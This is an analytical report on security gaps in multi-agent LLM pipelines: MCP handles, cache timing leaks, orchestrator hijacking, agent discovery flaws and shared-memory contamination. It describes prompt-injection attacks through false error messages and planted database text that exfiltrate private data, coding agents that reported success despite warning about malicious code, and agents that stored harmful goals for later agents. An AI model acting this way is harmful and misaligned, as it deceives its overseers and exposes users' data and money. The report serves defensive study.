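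Estimates of how common such clashes are depend on the counting method. Microsoft examined 1,470 servers and found 775 tools with clashing names. The most common name was "search", which 32 servers used. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) reports repeated names for 7,894 of 10,831 servers, or about 73%. Both figures describe public collections, and a clash does no harm unless one agent connects to both servers. Some software guards against clashes. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, adds a unique identifier to each tool's name, and a library from OpenAI stops with an error when names clash. Cursor also added server names, but it still ran the wrong tool.

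A tool's errors can enter the pipeline as data. MCP servers can set a flag to tell the host that a call failed, but they often leave it off and return the error as ordinary text. Microsoft collected 5,983 results without the flag, and a language model classified 3,536 of them (59%) as describing errors. Many of these messages were unclear. If the Matcher receives "error: job" where it expected an order number, it may store that text or pass it on, and the next agent gets no signal that the call failed.

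#### References that anyone can carry

The July version of MCP also changed how servers keep track of unfinished work. Previously, a server could give each connection a session ID. The ID went with every request, but the model normally never saw it. The new version has no sessions. A server that needs to keep information between calls returns a reference, called a handle, and the model includes it in later requests. In the project's example, one tool creates a shopping basket and returns its ID, and another tool uses the ID to add an item. The announcement of the release candidate describes this as an improvement because a model can see the handle, reason about it and pass it on.

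Handles appear in the agents' traces, so an auditor can more easily see who used which piece of stored work. But an agent can pass a handle to any agent that it shares text with. Suppose the Matcher creates a payment batch, the Checker approves it by its ID, and the Reader finds the ID in a shared history. If the bank's server accepts the ID from anyone with the right login, the Reader can add an item after the check, and the Payer will pay a batch that the Checker never saw in its final form. A server could prevent this by recording which agent created the batch, but only if the agents have separate credentials.

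Long-running tasks in MCP raised a similar problem. An earlier version let a client ask a server for a list of tasks. MCP's designers removed this function because, without sessions, they saw no safe way to limit the list to the tasks that the client should see. An agent can still ask about a task if it has the task's handle.

### Cache hits, delays and quotas

Agents that exchange no text can still affect each other, because they often use the same machines. The best-studied example is prompt caching. When a model processes a prompt, it computes intermediate results for each token that depend only on that token and the ones before it. A provider can save these results and reuse them for any later prompt that begins with exactly the same tokens. This saves a lot of computation, and for some models OpenAI discounts the reused tokens by 90%.

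A prompt cache makes the first word of the answer arrive sooner. If two users share the cache, one of them can infer from a fast answer that the other has recently sent a prompt with the same beginning. The cache never shows one user another user's text, unlike the cache that the invoice company added in May, which gave the Payer the text of an invoice.

In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 17 providers for prompt caching in September and October 2024. In the main test, one account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, and another account then sent a prompt with the same first 95%. The researchers compared 250 response times for these second prompts with 250 for completely new prompts. They detected caching at eight providers, seven of which shared at least one cache among all their customers. After the researchers reported this, at least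 five providers made changes, such as separating the caches of different organisations.

That separation seems to work, but only as well as the credentials behind it. Fahey (2026), in *CacheProbe*, tested three providers in late 2025, both directly and through OpenRouter, a gateway that passes its users' requests on to many providers. By default, OpenRouter uses its own credentials, so all its users look like one customer to the provider. Users can also supply their own keys. Fahey tested each arrangement with two separate user accounts:

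| Provider | Direct accounts | Gateway's shared credential | Gateway with users' own keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groq | No sharing detected | Cache hits in 100% of requests | No sharing detected |
| Fireworks | No sharing detected | Clear difference in response times | No sharing detected |
| OpenAI | No sharing detected | Cache hits in 4.8% of requests | No sharing detected |

Requests in the last two columns went through the same gateway, so the shared credential must have caused the sharing. Fahey used one model per provider and random prompts, so the percentages may not carry over to ordinary use. But the pattern fits what happened to the invoice company in July. Each provider kept its customers separate, but the gateway made many customers look like one to the provider. Inside a single company, this separation may not help at all. Gu and colleagues found that Anthropic and OpenAI shared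 caches within an organisation, as the providers' documentation said.

MCP could have a similar problem with actual text. In the July version, servers label some results, such as tool lists and documents, as "public" or "private". According to the project's *Caching hints* page, a shared cache may give a public result to anyone, but a private result belongs to a single authorization context. The default is private, with no caching. But if a developer allows private results to be cached and the four invoice agents use one credential, a cache could reasonably treat them as one context and give the Payer a document it had stored for the Reader.

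*Mirage* (2026), a defence proposed in November, reports that SGLang and vLLM, two widely used programs for running models, still respond faster after a cache hit, so a company that runs one model for all its agents could have this timing signal on its own machines. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) found that the signal's strength depends on the length of the shared beginning, model size, load and hardware. Gu and colleagues saw no clear effect of model size, but they tested this on only one provider's service.

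Such signals carry very little information, since each request reveals at most whether someone recently sent a prompt with the same beginning. Gu and colleagues tried to recover other users' prompts one token at a time and failed, because they couldn't reliably detect a single additional cached token and one wrong guess makes all later guesses useless. Repeating a measurement doesn't help much either, because the first attempt puts the guessed prompt into the cache. For short prompts, they did no better than chance. In Fahey's tests, cached requests to Groq from a single account even took longer on average than uncached ones, 0.77 seconds against 0.46. The clearest evidence often came from a response field containing the number of cached tokens, which resembles Lampson's idea of leaking data through the bill.

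A 200-character note takes 1,600 bits in a common encoding, so two cooperating agents would need at least 1,600 requests to send it by cache hits. The Payer could read the same note from a shared folder in one step. A delay also can't persuade an agent, because it enters the context only if a tool measures and reports it. These signals therefore mainly threaten secrecy. Someone who knows the wording of the invoice company's prompts might be able to tell whether it has recently processed an invoice from a particular supplier, but couldn't use the cache to get a false account number past the Checker.

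Exhausted quotas are different because they produce an error that agents and programs act on. Suppose the merged service account may make 1,000 supplier lookups a day. If the Reader uses them all up on a busy day, the Checker's next lookup fails. The Reader has passed on only one bit of information, probably unintentionally. If the pipeline stops, the company loses an afternoon of work. But if an engineer has configured it to treat suppliers as approved whenever the lookup is unavailable, anyone can disable that part of the check by sending enough invoices.

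## Orchestrators and their endpoints

When the Checker's supplier lookup fails, the orchestrator in many systems decides whether to stop, try again or go on to the Payer. If the orchestrator is a language model, it makes that decision based on the text it receives, so anyone who can influence that text can influence which agent runs next.

### One round of orchestration

Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026), in *OMNI-LEAK*, tested an orchestrator of a kind that is popular in industry. It breaks the user's request into subtasks, decides which agent should handle each one, and sends that agent an instruction in ordinary language. It then reads the agent's report, asks again if something is unclear, and either starts another agent or writes the final answer. Each round is a choice of this form:

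next agent and instruction = choose(user's request, plan, reports so far)

Suppose the invoice company replaces its fixed order with an orchestrator like this. For most invoices, the orchestrator still starts the Reader, Matcher, Checker and Payer in turn. But if the Matcher can't find an order, the orchestrator can send the Reader back to reread the order number, even though no engineer wrote a rule for that case. This flexibility is the main reason to use a model here. It also means the drawing now shows the usual order instead of the only possible one.

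In commercial products, much of this happens out of sight. The security company AppOmni reconstructed what happens when someone starts an agent in ServiceNow, a platform that companies use for support tickets and other internal work. The platform drafts a plan and saves the user's name and messages in short-term memory. A planner returns a series of subtasks, which the orchestrator queues and runs in order. AppOmni had to infer some of these steps because ServiceNow hides part of the code.

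### False reports and the next choice

Triedman and colleagues tested whether a false status report could make a system run a harmful program. In their experiments, a user asks the system to open a file or web page written by an attacker. The text looks like an error message and claims that the file must be run before it can be read. The agent that opened the file reports this to the orchestrator, which asks another agent to run the program. The attack can work even if the first agent only reports accurately what it saw.

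The researchers used three frameworks (AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT) with five orchestration methods between them, and four models from OpenAI and Google. For each combination of model and method, they tried three error messages and two wordings of the user's request, ten times each. They changed the agent that runs code so that it recorded the attempt and stopped.

With web pages, the systems tried to run the program in 45% to 64% of runs, depending on the orchestration method. The paper's results for individual models imply higher averages for AutoGen (67% to 77%), so the summary probably swaps the figures for web pages and local files. Older attacks, which give an agent a direct instruction, worked in at most 1% of runs. Systems using GPT-4o never ran the same kind of program when a user openly asked for it, but they tried to run it in 58% to 90% of runs after reading a false error message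 on a web page.

Refusals and warnings could also get lost between agents. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent recognised the program as malicious and wrote warnings into the code, but reported success to the orchestrator, which then had the code run. The invoice company would have the same problem if the Checker wrote its doubts in a comment field and returned the status "complete".

Having AutoGen's agents take turns in a fixed order, with no model choosing between them, did not prevent the attack. They still tried to run the program from a web page in 60% to 100% of runs, depending on the model. This is probably because the agents shared a history, so the agent that runs code could read the false error message when its turn came.

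These experiments used models from 2024, but later work has found similar weaknesses. In *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS*, the security company Trail of Bits reproduced the attack on Google's ADK but gave no success rates. *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2026) reports that attacks on the planning agent succeeded in 81% to 86% of attempts across three models, including GPT-5-mini. These attacks shortened the pipeline by altering the plan to leave out agents, which in the invoice pipeline could include the Checker. For any one type of attack, success rates differed by at most seven percentage points between models, which suggests that replacing the model would not help much.

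*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) found lower rates in a system of six agents that analysed companies' financial filings. In 32% of attempts, attackers got the orchestrator to send work to an unsuitable agent, for example sensitive work to a coding agent that lacked the compliance rules. In 24% of attempts, they stopped it from ending a compromised run. These figures are on the high side for the system tested, because the researchers revised attacks that failed and reported only the most vulnerable of three models for each type of attack. The models were also old, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

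### Which agent the orchestrator believes

An orchestrator often receives conflicting reports. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studied how it decides between them, using newer models such as GPT-5.6-Sol and Kimi-K3. In each of the 1,890 tasks, an orchestrator could consult four agents, one of which had a harmful goal. The orchestrator saw a label for each agent, which might give the agent's model, whether that model was a top or a cheaper version, or whether it belonged to the orchestrator's own model family. Some labels were false.

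In one task, a user asked for more disk space, and the system had a cleaning tool whose script deleted every cache folder. An agent falsely labeled as a member of the orchestrator's own family got permission to run the tool, while the agent that really belonged to that family only inspected the script. A third agent checked the result after the files were gone.

Even when another agent had contradicted the risky one, the orchestrator followed the risky agent's advice or let it act in 72.0% of cases, averaged over 16 combinations of orchestrator and supporting software, with rates from 48% to 100%. The average covers only runs with a contradiction, and many had none. When orchestrators could decide how many agents to consult, no agent contradicted another in 73.2% of tasks. The researchers list 760 of their 27,826 valid runs under this failure. A language model judged the runs, and its verdicts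 agreed fairly well with those of experts on a sample of 96.

Labels greatly affected which reports the orchestrator received. It obtained the risky agent's response in 25.9% of tasks with true family labels and in 74.6% with reversed labels. In the paper's examples, however, the models behind the labels also changed, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

Consulting more agents helped only partly. When orchestrators had to consult all four, they adopted unsafe advice in 33.5% of the tasks where an agent gave it, down from 63.8%, but this cut the spread of the risk, also measured as a share of tasks, by only five percentage points. The timing of corrections mattered more. When all four agents replied and the orchestrator corrected its decision before anyone acted, the risk spread in 13.4% of tasks, compared with 56.5% when the correction came later. In the invoice company, a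 second opinion would help little after the Payer has instructed the bank.

Proving that the labels were true did not fix this when Mao and colleagues tried it with one orchestrator, MiniMax-M3. The harm score rose under all three sets of supporting software. A verified label gave the orchestrator more reason to trust an agent whose advice was still bad. Hiding the labels improved most of the measures, but the harm score fell in only one of the three cases. Paul and Nandy, however, report that cryptographic signatures on messages cut the success rate of attacks passed between agents from 31% to 2.8%. It is hard to explain such a large reduction, because a signature can stop an outsider from forging a message, but an agent that repeats a planted instruction would still sign it.

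An auditor should therefore find out who can edit the names and descriptions that an orchestrator reads. If the invoice company keeps them in a shared list, any agent that can edit the list can affect which Checker gets the next invoice, without sending a message.

### Data that meets in the orchestrator's context

Agents that never exchange messages can still pass data to each other through the orchestrator, which reads every report and writes every instruction. Naik and colleagues asked their orchestrator to write instructions that an agent could follow without knowing the background. This is sensible, but it encourages the orchestrator to copy details from one agent's report into another's instructions. For example, when the orchestrator tells the Payer to pay an invoice, it might add the Reader's remark that the supplier has new bank details.

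Naik and colleagues tested this kind of path with a database agent that answered questions about employees and a notification agent that sent emails. Neither agent had information about the other. The database had a public table and a private table of social security numbers. The database agent could open the private table only if the current user was allowed to see it.

The attacker had no such right but could put text in a field of the public table, where the researchers planted an instruction. Later, a user with full access asked an ordinary question, such as which department Mark works in. The database agent read the planted text, fetched the private numbers using that user's rights, and included them in its report with a request to send them on. The orchestrator gave them to the notification agent, which emailed them to the attacker. The access rules worked as designed throughout, because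 the user was allowed to see the numbers.

The researchers ran this 3,000 times for each of five models, varying the planted text, the user's question and the size of the database. They measured how many questions it took, on average, to produce one leak:

| Model used for all agents | Attacker knows how the database is organised | Attacker doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 4–6 | 7–9 |
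| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9–17 | 14–20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17–23 | 34–56 |
| o4-mini | 500 with the smallest database, otherwise no leak | No leak |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No leak | No leak |

Naik and colleagues calculate that even one leak every 500 questions would expose the data of a 100-person company within five days, assuming that each person asks one question a day and that every question brings up the planted text. Users might have noticed that something was wrong, because GPT-4.1 answered only 62% to 78% of ordinary questions correctly with the planted text, compared with 92% to 100% without it.

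A strong orchestrator did not protect the system when the agents under it were vulnerable. A system with a Claude Sonnet 4 orchestrator and GPT-4.1 mini agents leaked once every 6 to 16 questions. The database agent had paraphrased the planted instruction, which hid its source, so the orchestrator saw no clear sign of an attack. When the models were swapped, leaks were rare or absent. For the invoice company, a strong orchestrator would therefore not make up for a Reader that summarises a fraudster's note as ordinary supplier information.

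Claude Sonnet 4's good result also depended on the route the attacker used. In another version of the test, the researchers removed the notification agent and had the attacker ask the system to copy the private data into the public table. Systems with a Claude Sonnet 4 orchestrator then leaked once every 78 to 500 questions. The researchers suspect that training had made the model avoid suspicious email addresses in particular. All five models date from 2025, so current models may leak at different rates, but the connection between the two agents does not depend on the model.

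#### Agent discovery in ServiceNow

AppOmni found a similar path in ServiceNow, where agents can discover each other without a workflow connecting them. Its researcher Aaron Costello set up two built-in agents. One summarised and categorised support tickets, and the other could read and change records. He also created a user who could open tickets but couldn't read anyone else's.

This user wrote an instruction into a ticket. When an administrator asked the first agent to handle it, the agent looked for help with the extra task, and the platform brought in the second agent. That agent copied the contents of a confidential ticket into the user's own ticket, where the user could read them. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was enabled throughout.

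Three defaults made this possible. ServiceNow put agents in the same team if they served the same chat channel, and it marked each one as discoverable, so the orchestrator could choose any of them. It also ran agents with the rights of whoever started the conversation, here the administrator, rather than those of the ticket's author. According to the AI Agent Index, a public catalogue of agent products, customers can restrict who may discover or start an agent. But a list of permitted users would probably not have stopped this run, because an administrator started it.

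The Hacker News (2025) reported the finding in November and quoted Costello saying that it "isn't a bug in the AI". ServiceNow confirmed that the behaviour was intended and clarified its documentation. The attack worked only if the agents' tools could run without human approval. The AI Agent Index lists the finding as research into a risk, not as an incident.

### Starting an agent from outside

In all these cases, the run began in the normal way. A more direct route is to start the agent that matters and skip everything before it. If the Payer runs as a separate service, the orchestrator starts it by sending a request to its endpoint, the address at which it accepts requests. The Payer comes last only because the orchestrator calls it last. Any other program that can reach the endpoint and pass its login check can start the Payer with its own input.

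The caller doesn't have to be an attacker. Suppose an engineer at the invoice company wants to clear a backlog and writes a script that sends 60 invoices straight to the Payer. The payments go through, but the orchestrator's log has no record of them because the orchestrator took no part. An auditor who looks only at that log will correctly conclude that every payment in it passed the Checker, but will miss the 60 the script sent.

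In October 2025, AppOmni reported a flaw in ServiceNow that let outsiders start agents in this way. ServiceNow had added connections through which other companies' agents could call its own. These connections all accepted a single secret, shared across all customers, and matched callers to user accounts by email address alone. AppOmni showed that someone who knew an administrator's email address could start an agent with that administrator's rights, without a password. In its demonstration, a sample agent that ServiceNow shipped with the product created a new account with full privileges.

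The same research showed that an agent could run without being deployed to a chat channel, as long as it was active and the calling user had permission. A customer who listed its deployed agents would therefore have missed the sample agent. ServiceNow fixed the flaw (CVE-2025-12420) on 30 October, a week after AppOmni reported it, and has removed the sample agent.

#### The Ruflo flaw

Ruflo, formerly called Claude Flow, is an open-source platform that can coordinate up to 100 agents on a shared task. Researchers at Noma Labs found that its default installation left the MCP bridge, the central connection between agents and tools, open to anyone who could reach it over the network. The bridge gave access to 233 tools for running commands, using databases, managing agents and storing memories, according to SecurityWeek's *Critical Ruflo Flaw Lets Attackers Spawn Rogue AI Swarms*.

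The bridge accepted requests from every network the machine was connected to and did not require a login. Together, these two settings let an outsider run commands in the bridge's container, read the owner's keys for AI providers, read stored conversations and start new agents at the owner's expense. The outsider could also alter the agents' stored memories, and those changes can remain after the repair. None of this required an orchestrator to plan the task or an earlier agent to run, so a Checker anywhere in the owner's pipeline would have made no difference.

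Noma disclosed the flaw on 30 June 2026, and Ruflo released a fix within 24 hours, according to SC Media's *Maximum severity vulnerability in Ruflo AI platform allows memory tampering* (2026). MITRE's public record, *Ruflo* (2026), followed on 9 July. It gives the flaw, CVE-2026-59726, the maximum severity score of 10. As of that date, the US cybersecurity agency CISA had noted no exploitation.

A month earlier, CIRCL's *CVE-2026-10281 (GCVE-0-2026-10281)* (2026) described the same flaw as Ruflo's, a missing login check, in another orchestrator, claw-orchestrator. This is an old and ordinary error in web services, but it does more damage in an orchestrator because a single address gives access to many agents and tools.

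### Central control as protection and as risk

Despite these problems, sending all work through one orchestrator has real benefits. The orchestrator can keep a single record of which agent ran, when, and with what input, so an auditor doesn't have to piece the run together from four sets of logs. Naik and colleagues also say the design makes oversight clearer. They add that an agent unaware of the others can do less harm if someone takes it over, although their own attack shows that this protection is limited.

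A central point is also a natural place to enforce rules. SANS, a security training organisation, recommends a checkpoint between agents and their tools that identifies the caller and authorises every action. Trail of Bits argues that security checks belong in the orchestration layer because a check inside one agent covers only the routes its designer thought of. In one of its demonstrations, the web-browsing agent checked incoming pages for attacks, but the harmful text arrived in the web address the user supplied.

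To measure the benefit of central monitoring, Paul and Nandy added a monitor that checked messages between agents against a list of permitted connections and for unusual patterns. It reduced the success rate of attacks on the orchestrator's coordination from 28% to 4.5%. But the monitor checked only messages, so it would not have detected the note in the invoice company's folder.

The opposing argument is that an orchestrator brings together everything the designers wanted to keep apart. Noma called Ruflo's bridge its "central nervous system" because every tool call and every use of memory passed through it. The bridge was therefore an excellent place for a login check, and leaving the check out exposed everything at once.

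OpenAI's guidance helps compare designs by distinguishing what an agent can reach, the harm still possible once security controls apply, and the most serious action the agent can complete before someone or something else has to make an independent decision. The Reader can reach the invoice mailbox, and the Payer can reach the bank. An orchestrator that can start both agents can reach the mailbox and the bank through them. If nothing outside the orchestrator has to approve a payment, the most serious action it can complete is a payment to a fraudster.

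Adding an orchestrator had mixed effects on leaks in tests by Naik and colleagues. When the attacker wanted private data copied into the public table, a GPT-4.1 database agent working alone leaked once every 167 to 250 questions, but the system with an orchestrator leaked once every 42 to 63. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the orchestrator made leaks somewhat less frequent, from once every 23 to 39 questions to once every 24 to 62. A central orchestrator can therefore make a system safer or more dangerous, even when the agents and the attacker's aim stay the same.

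Separating the orchestrator's two jobs resolves much of the disagreement. Choosing the next agent flexibly requires a model that reads reports, but keeping a log and enforcing a rule doesn't. The model could propose the next step, and a plain program could refuse to start the Payer unless the Checker had approved the same invoice, amount and account number. A false report could still waste time, but it couldn't make the pipeline skip the Checker.

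Fixed rules of this kind leave two gaps. AutoGen's agents were vulnerable even when they ran in a fixed order, so the program would also have to keep the Reader's text out of the Payer's context and pass on only the approved fields. The Payer's endpoint would have to accept calls only from that program and reject all others, including those from the engineer with 60 overdue invoices.

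## Shared memory

Even with that program in place, CrewAI's memory feature could put a sentence from an old invoice into the Payer's prompt, because the sentence would come from the memory store rather than from another agent or the orchestrator.

### From a write to an effect

An entry in a memory store changes what another agent does in four steps. First, an agent writes the entry. A search or listing then exposes the entry, or at least its name, to a second agent during its work. The second agent reads the content into its context and then acts on it. For example, if the Reader stores a remark that a supplier has changed banks, nothing happens until the supplier's next invoice prompts a search that finds it, and even then the Payer may ignore the remark.

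When an agent lists the store's contents itself, it sees the names and decides which entries to open, so exposure and reading are separate events. With CrewAI's automatic memory they happen together, so the agent has read the entry before making any choice. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, describe systems of this kind with two operations:

text added to the prompt = search(store, new task)

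store after the run = update(store before the run, record of the run)

A memory update may extract facts, merge entries or rewrite them, so a later agent may read text that no earlier agent wrote.

Shared memory can lose information that a later agent needs. A simple store keeps a name and a value but not which agent wrote it. If the Payer reads "bank details confirmed", it can't tell whether the Checker confirmed the details or the Reader copied the phrase from an invoice.

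One agent can also overwrite another's data if both use the same key, the name under which a store keeps a value. If the Matcher and the Checker both save their work under "result", the second write replaces the first. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports a similar fault in the scoring stage of SWE-bench Pro, a test for coding agents. Separate attempts at the same task produced different result files, but one attempt could overwrite another's in a shared workspace.

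Summaries may drop conditions. If the Checker writes that an account is approved for one invoice, pending a call to the supplier, a summary might keep only "account approved". *Your agent's memory is a software supply chain* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) gives the example of an agent that leaves a summary without an important constraint. *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) uses the term memory laundering for contaminated text that a system summarises and later reuses. A one-line summary of the fraudster's note on invoice 4471 could look like the company's own record, even though the note itself looked like a request from outside.

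Entries also outlive the run that produced them. Idan Habler, a security researcher at Cisco, says in Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* that companies often mistake the permanence of an agent's memory for accuracy. A stored rule may be out of date or come from a successful manipulation.

### Designs that share a store on purpose

Computer scientists have long used this path deliberately. In the 1980s, David Gelernter developed Linda, which coordinates programs through a *tuple space*. One program puts a short list of values, called a tuple, into a shared space, and another retrieves it by specifying a pattern, such as any tuple that begins with "invoice". The two programs don't need to know about each other or run at the same time.

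In a *blackboard system*, specialist programs build up a solution in pieces in a common store. The classic example is Hearsay-II, a speech recognition system from the 1970s. One program might propose syllables and another might combine them into words, while a control program selected which one ran next.

*Stigmergy* is the more general idea of coordination through traces that actions leave in a shared medium. The term comes from research on termites, which build nests without a plan or leader because the material one termite deposits prompts others to add to it. Engineers have used the idea to design algorithms based on ant behaviour.

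Sharing notes can save agents a lot of work. Shub Argha, of the software company Arcade.dev, describes a coding agent that spent 30 turns and $1.31 exploring a project before it could answer a question. A second agent that read the first one's notes needed 5 turns and $0.16. These figures come from a demonstration rather than an average, and the savings depend on the model and on how often agents reuse the notes.

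Programmers who use a tuple space or a blackboard know that it is shared and agree on what to put there. Agents in an ordinary pipeline may not know that a store is shared or have any agreement about its contents. An experiment at Tampere University in Finland tested whether such agents would use a shared store anyway.

### The Tampere experiment

Abrahamsson and colleagues gave four agents a short arithmetic task each and one shared store for their intermediate results. The instructions described the store as "a persistent key/value store attached to this workspace". No prompt mentioned other agents, and the agents had no way to send messages.

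Two of the agents each held half of a calculation. In one version, each had to multiply the digit sum of its own number by the digit sum of the other's number, which it did not have. The other two agents had tasks they could complete alone. At each step, an agent could list the store's keys, read one, write one or submit its answer. A listing showed only the names of the keys, and nothing showed who had written them.

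The researchers call one run with four agents a world. In the world they traced, which used the model gpt-6-astra, agent 0 had to add the digits of 861298, and agent 2 those of 659838. Their tasks called the two results C_B and C_A:

| Step | Agent 0 | Agent 2 | Agent 1 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Lists keys, finds none | Lists keys, finds none | Lists keys, finds none | Lists keys, finds none |
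| 1 | Writes C_B = 34 | Writes C_A = 39 | Writes eighth_term = 52 | Writes eighth_term = 77 |
| 2 | Lists keys, sees three | Lists keys, sees three | Reads eighth_term, gets 77 | Reads eighth_term, gets 77 |
| 3 | Reads C_A, gets 39 | Reads C_B, gets 34 | Submits 52 | Submits 77 |
| 4 | Lists keys again | Lists keys again | | |
| 5 | Submits 1326 | Submits 1326 | | |

The correct answer was 34 × 39 = 1326, and both agents reached it in under three minutes. All four stages of the path are visible: agent 2 wrote 39 at step 1, the listing exposed its key to agent 0 at step 2, and agent 0 read the number at step 3 and used it in its answer at step 5. Agents 1 and 3 chose the same key for unrelated results, so agent 3's value replaced agent 1's, but agent 1 ignored it.

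#### Nine models and two implementations

The researchers repeated this with nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, usually in 50 worlds each. They counted a cross-agent read whenever an agent read a key whose current value came from another agent. They counted a joint success when the two agents that each had half of the calculation both submitted the right answer.

A second researcher in the group rebuilt the experiment from a written protocol, without access to the original system or its results. This replication first used new wording and then the original prompts. The table shows the original study and the replication with the original prompts. "Wrote" means that at least one of the two agents with halves of the calculation saved something:

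| Model | Wrote | Cross-agent read | Joint success | Cross-agent read in replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-astra | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 48 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| gpt-5.4 | 48 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 34 of 50 | No estimate; 49 of 50 worlds lost |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 34 of 49 | 26 of 49 | 12 of 49 | 7 of 28 |
| gpt-5-nano | 49 of 49 | 45 of 49 | 15 of 49 | 42 of 50 |
| claude-haiku-4-5 | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 30 of 40 | 50 of 50 |
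| claude-sonnet-5 | 9 of 50 | 2 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 4 of 50 |
| gemini-3.8-flash | 30 of 96 | 6 of 96 | 1 of 96 | 4 of 47 |
| gemini-3.7-flash | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 49 |
| gemini-3.1-pro-preview | 1 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

Use of the path varied mainly with whether the agents wrote anything, and did not consistently rise or fall with model size. Across both implementations, an agent saw another agent's entry in a listing in 501 worlds, and a cross-agent read followed in 493 of them. The two Gemini models that never made a cross-agent read in the original study did look in the store, but found no entries from other agents.

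The researchers put the missing numbers in the store before the agents started, to test whether models that rarely write entries would use one they found. Gemini-3.7-flash then had a joint success in all 50 worlds in both implementations, and claude-sonnet-5 in 48 and 50. A model that rarely writes is therefore not a safe choice for the Payer, which only has to read. The study didn't mix models within a world, but a Reader running on a model that saves many notes could probably pass the numbers to a Payer running on one that saves none.

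#### A private store and one sentence

In November 2026, the researchers ran an extension to find out what caused the joint successes. They gave each agent a private store with the same instructions and operations, so the only change was that agents could no longer see each other's entries. For gpt-6-astra, joint successes fell from 49 of 50 to 0 of 50 in one implementation and from 47 of 50 to 0 of 50 in the other. The agents kept writing in every world, and they used the store more because they kept looking for a number that never arrived. They averaged 6.2 operations per agent instead of 5.0 in the original implementation.

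A small change to the prompt had almost as large an effect. The original prompt told agents to keep working through obstacles and to "check your workspace again before submitting". Removing the second instruction cut gpt-6-astra's cross-agent reads from 50 of 50 worlds to 1 of 50 in both implementations.

This happened because every agent with half of the calculation listed the keys at the start, when the store was empty, and its partner typically wrote something one step later. With the sentence, 99 of 100 such agents in the original implementation and 97 of 100 in the replication looked again after their partner had written. Without it, none did, and agents wrote to the store in only 28 of 50 worlds in the original and 23 of 50 in the replication, instead of all 50.

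The effect was weaker or absent in other models. For gpt-5.4-mini, removing the sentence cut cross-agent reads from 33 to 11 of 50 worlds in the original implementation. The replication showed no clear change, but it lost many of that model's worlds to incorrectly formatted replies. Claude-sonnet-5 rarely made a cross-agent read with or without the sentence, so there was little to reduce.

An engineer at the invoice company could easily add a similar sentence to make the Payer more careful. A reviewer would probably read it as a quality instruction and wouldn't ask which other agents write to the workspace. But the sentence could turn a path that the Payer almost never uses into one it uses for every invoice.

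#### Collisions and intent

A count of cross-agent reads can make agents appear to cooperate when they have only chosen the same key. In the replication with new wording, gpt-5-nano made cross-agent reads in 17 of 50 worlds, but it never listed the keys and had no joint successes. Many of its keys were generic names such as "calc" and "temp". In 61 of its 76 cross-agent reads, the agent tried to read back its own entry and got a value that another agent had written over it. Excluding keys that the reading agent had itself written leaves only 2 of the 17 worlds.

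An auditor should include these collisions when looking for bypasses, though not when looking for cooperation. If the Reader and the Payer both save an account number under "temp", the Payer may read the Reader's number and use it. This matters to the company even though neither agent was looking for the other's work.

A read that leads to the right answer doesn't prove that either agent meant to communicate. With the sentence about checking again, gpt-6-astra's agents wrote in all 50 worlds, whether the store was shared or private. Without it, they wrote at similar rates in shared stores (28 and 23 of 50) and private ones (27 and 20). The agents couldn't tell which kind of store they had, so this doesn't rule out intent, but it is consistent with agents making notes for themselves.

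The agents that read the entries rarely seemed to think of other agents either. The researchers searched the recorded reasoning of 381 agents that each had half of the calculation and had read an entry written by another agent. Only 21 mentioned another party, and none of those 21 ran on gpt-6-astra. Most agents treated the read as looking up a number named in their task.

Agents can write for other agents under different conditions, as agents at OpenAI did in July 2026. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) also describes experiments in which researchers gave agents harmful goals that the agents could store for a later agent to pursue. When the researchers switched off the memory feature, some agents used shared files instead. An access log would look much the same whether or not the agents intended to communicate, so intent is a poor basis for deciding whether a path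 matters.

The Tampere tasks made the path easy to use by naming the missing number, and 396 of the 615 cross-agent reads in the original study used a key from the task text. With the second researcher's wording, gpt-6-astra's agents still made cross-agent reads in 41 of 50 worlds, but joint successes fell to 13. The rates for other models also fell, partly for technical reasons such as the software rejecting any reply with text before the command, which removed every claude-haiku-4-5 world. The experiment shows that agents can use a store in this way without anyone telling them it is shared, but its percentages don't predict how often business agents will do so.

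### Contamination without an attacker

The entries in the Tampere store were correct and helped the agents, but an entry can be correct for one person or task and wrong for the next. Yang, Li and colleagues studied this in *No Attacker Needed* (2026), in which one agent serves several users and keeps what it learns from them in a common store. In one example, a user asks for the number of patients last year and explains that "last year" means the past 12 months. The agent stores this definition. When a later user asks the same question but means the calendar year, the agent answers 2 instead of 0.

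The researchers tested 34 conventions of this kind, including rules for rounding costs and for counting patients. Two sets of tests used an agent that answers questions about hospital records, and a third used an assistant in a shared chat workspace. The stored convention changed the later user's result in 57% to 71% of runs, depending on the data. These rates are high partly because the researchers wrote conventions that would conflict with later tasks and chose related test tasks. The agents also ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

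The failures were hard to notice. With one of the two hospital databases, 98% of the contaminated runs that failed gave a wrong answer instead of no answer. Having a model clean each entry before saving it helped less with hospital records than with chat, because the cleaning often removed the sentence describing the convention but left the convention in stored program code. The invoice company could have the same problem if staff told the Matcher to accept a 5% difference for one supplier while exchange rates were unstable. The Matcher might save the rule without the supplier's name and then accept overcharges from every supplier.

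#### Whose password is it?

A login in a shared store can do more damage than a rounding rule stored there. *Whose Credential Is It?* (So, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a shared store of 763 logins in a simulated world of apps with 99 users. When an agent searched the store for one user's task, the results included another user's login for 84.7% of the apps the task needed.

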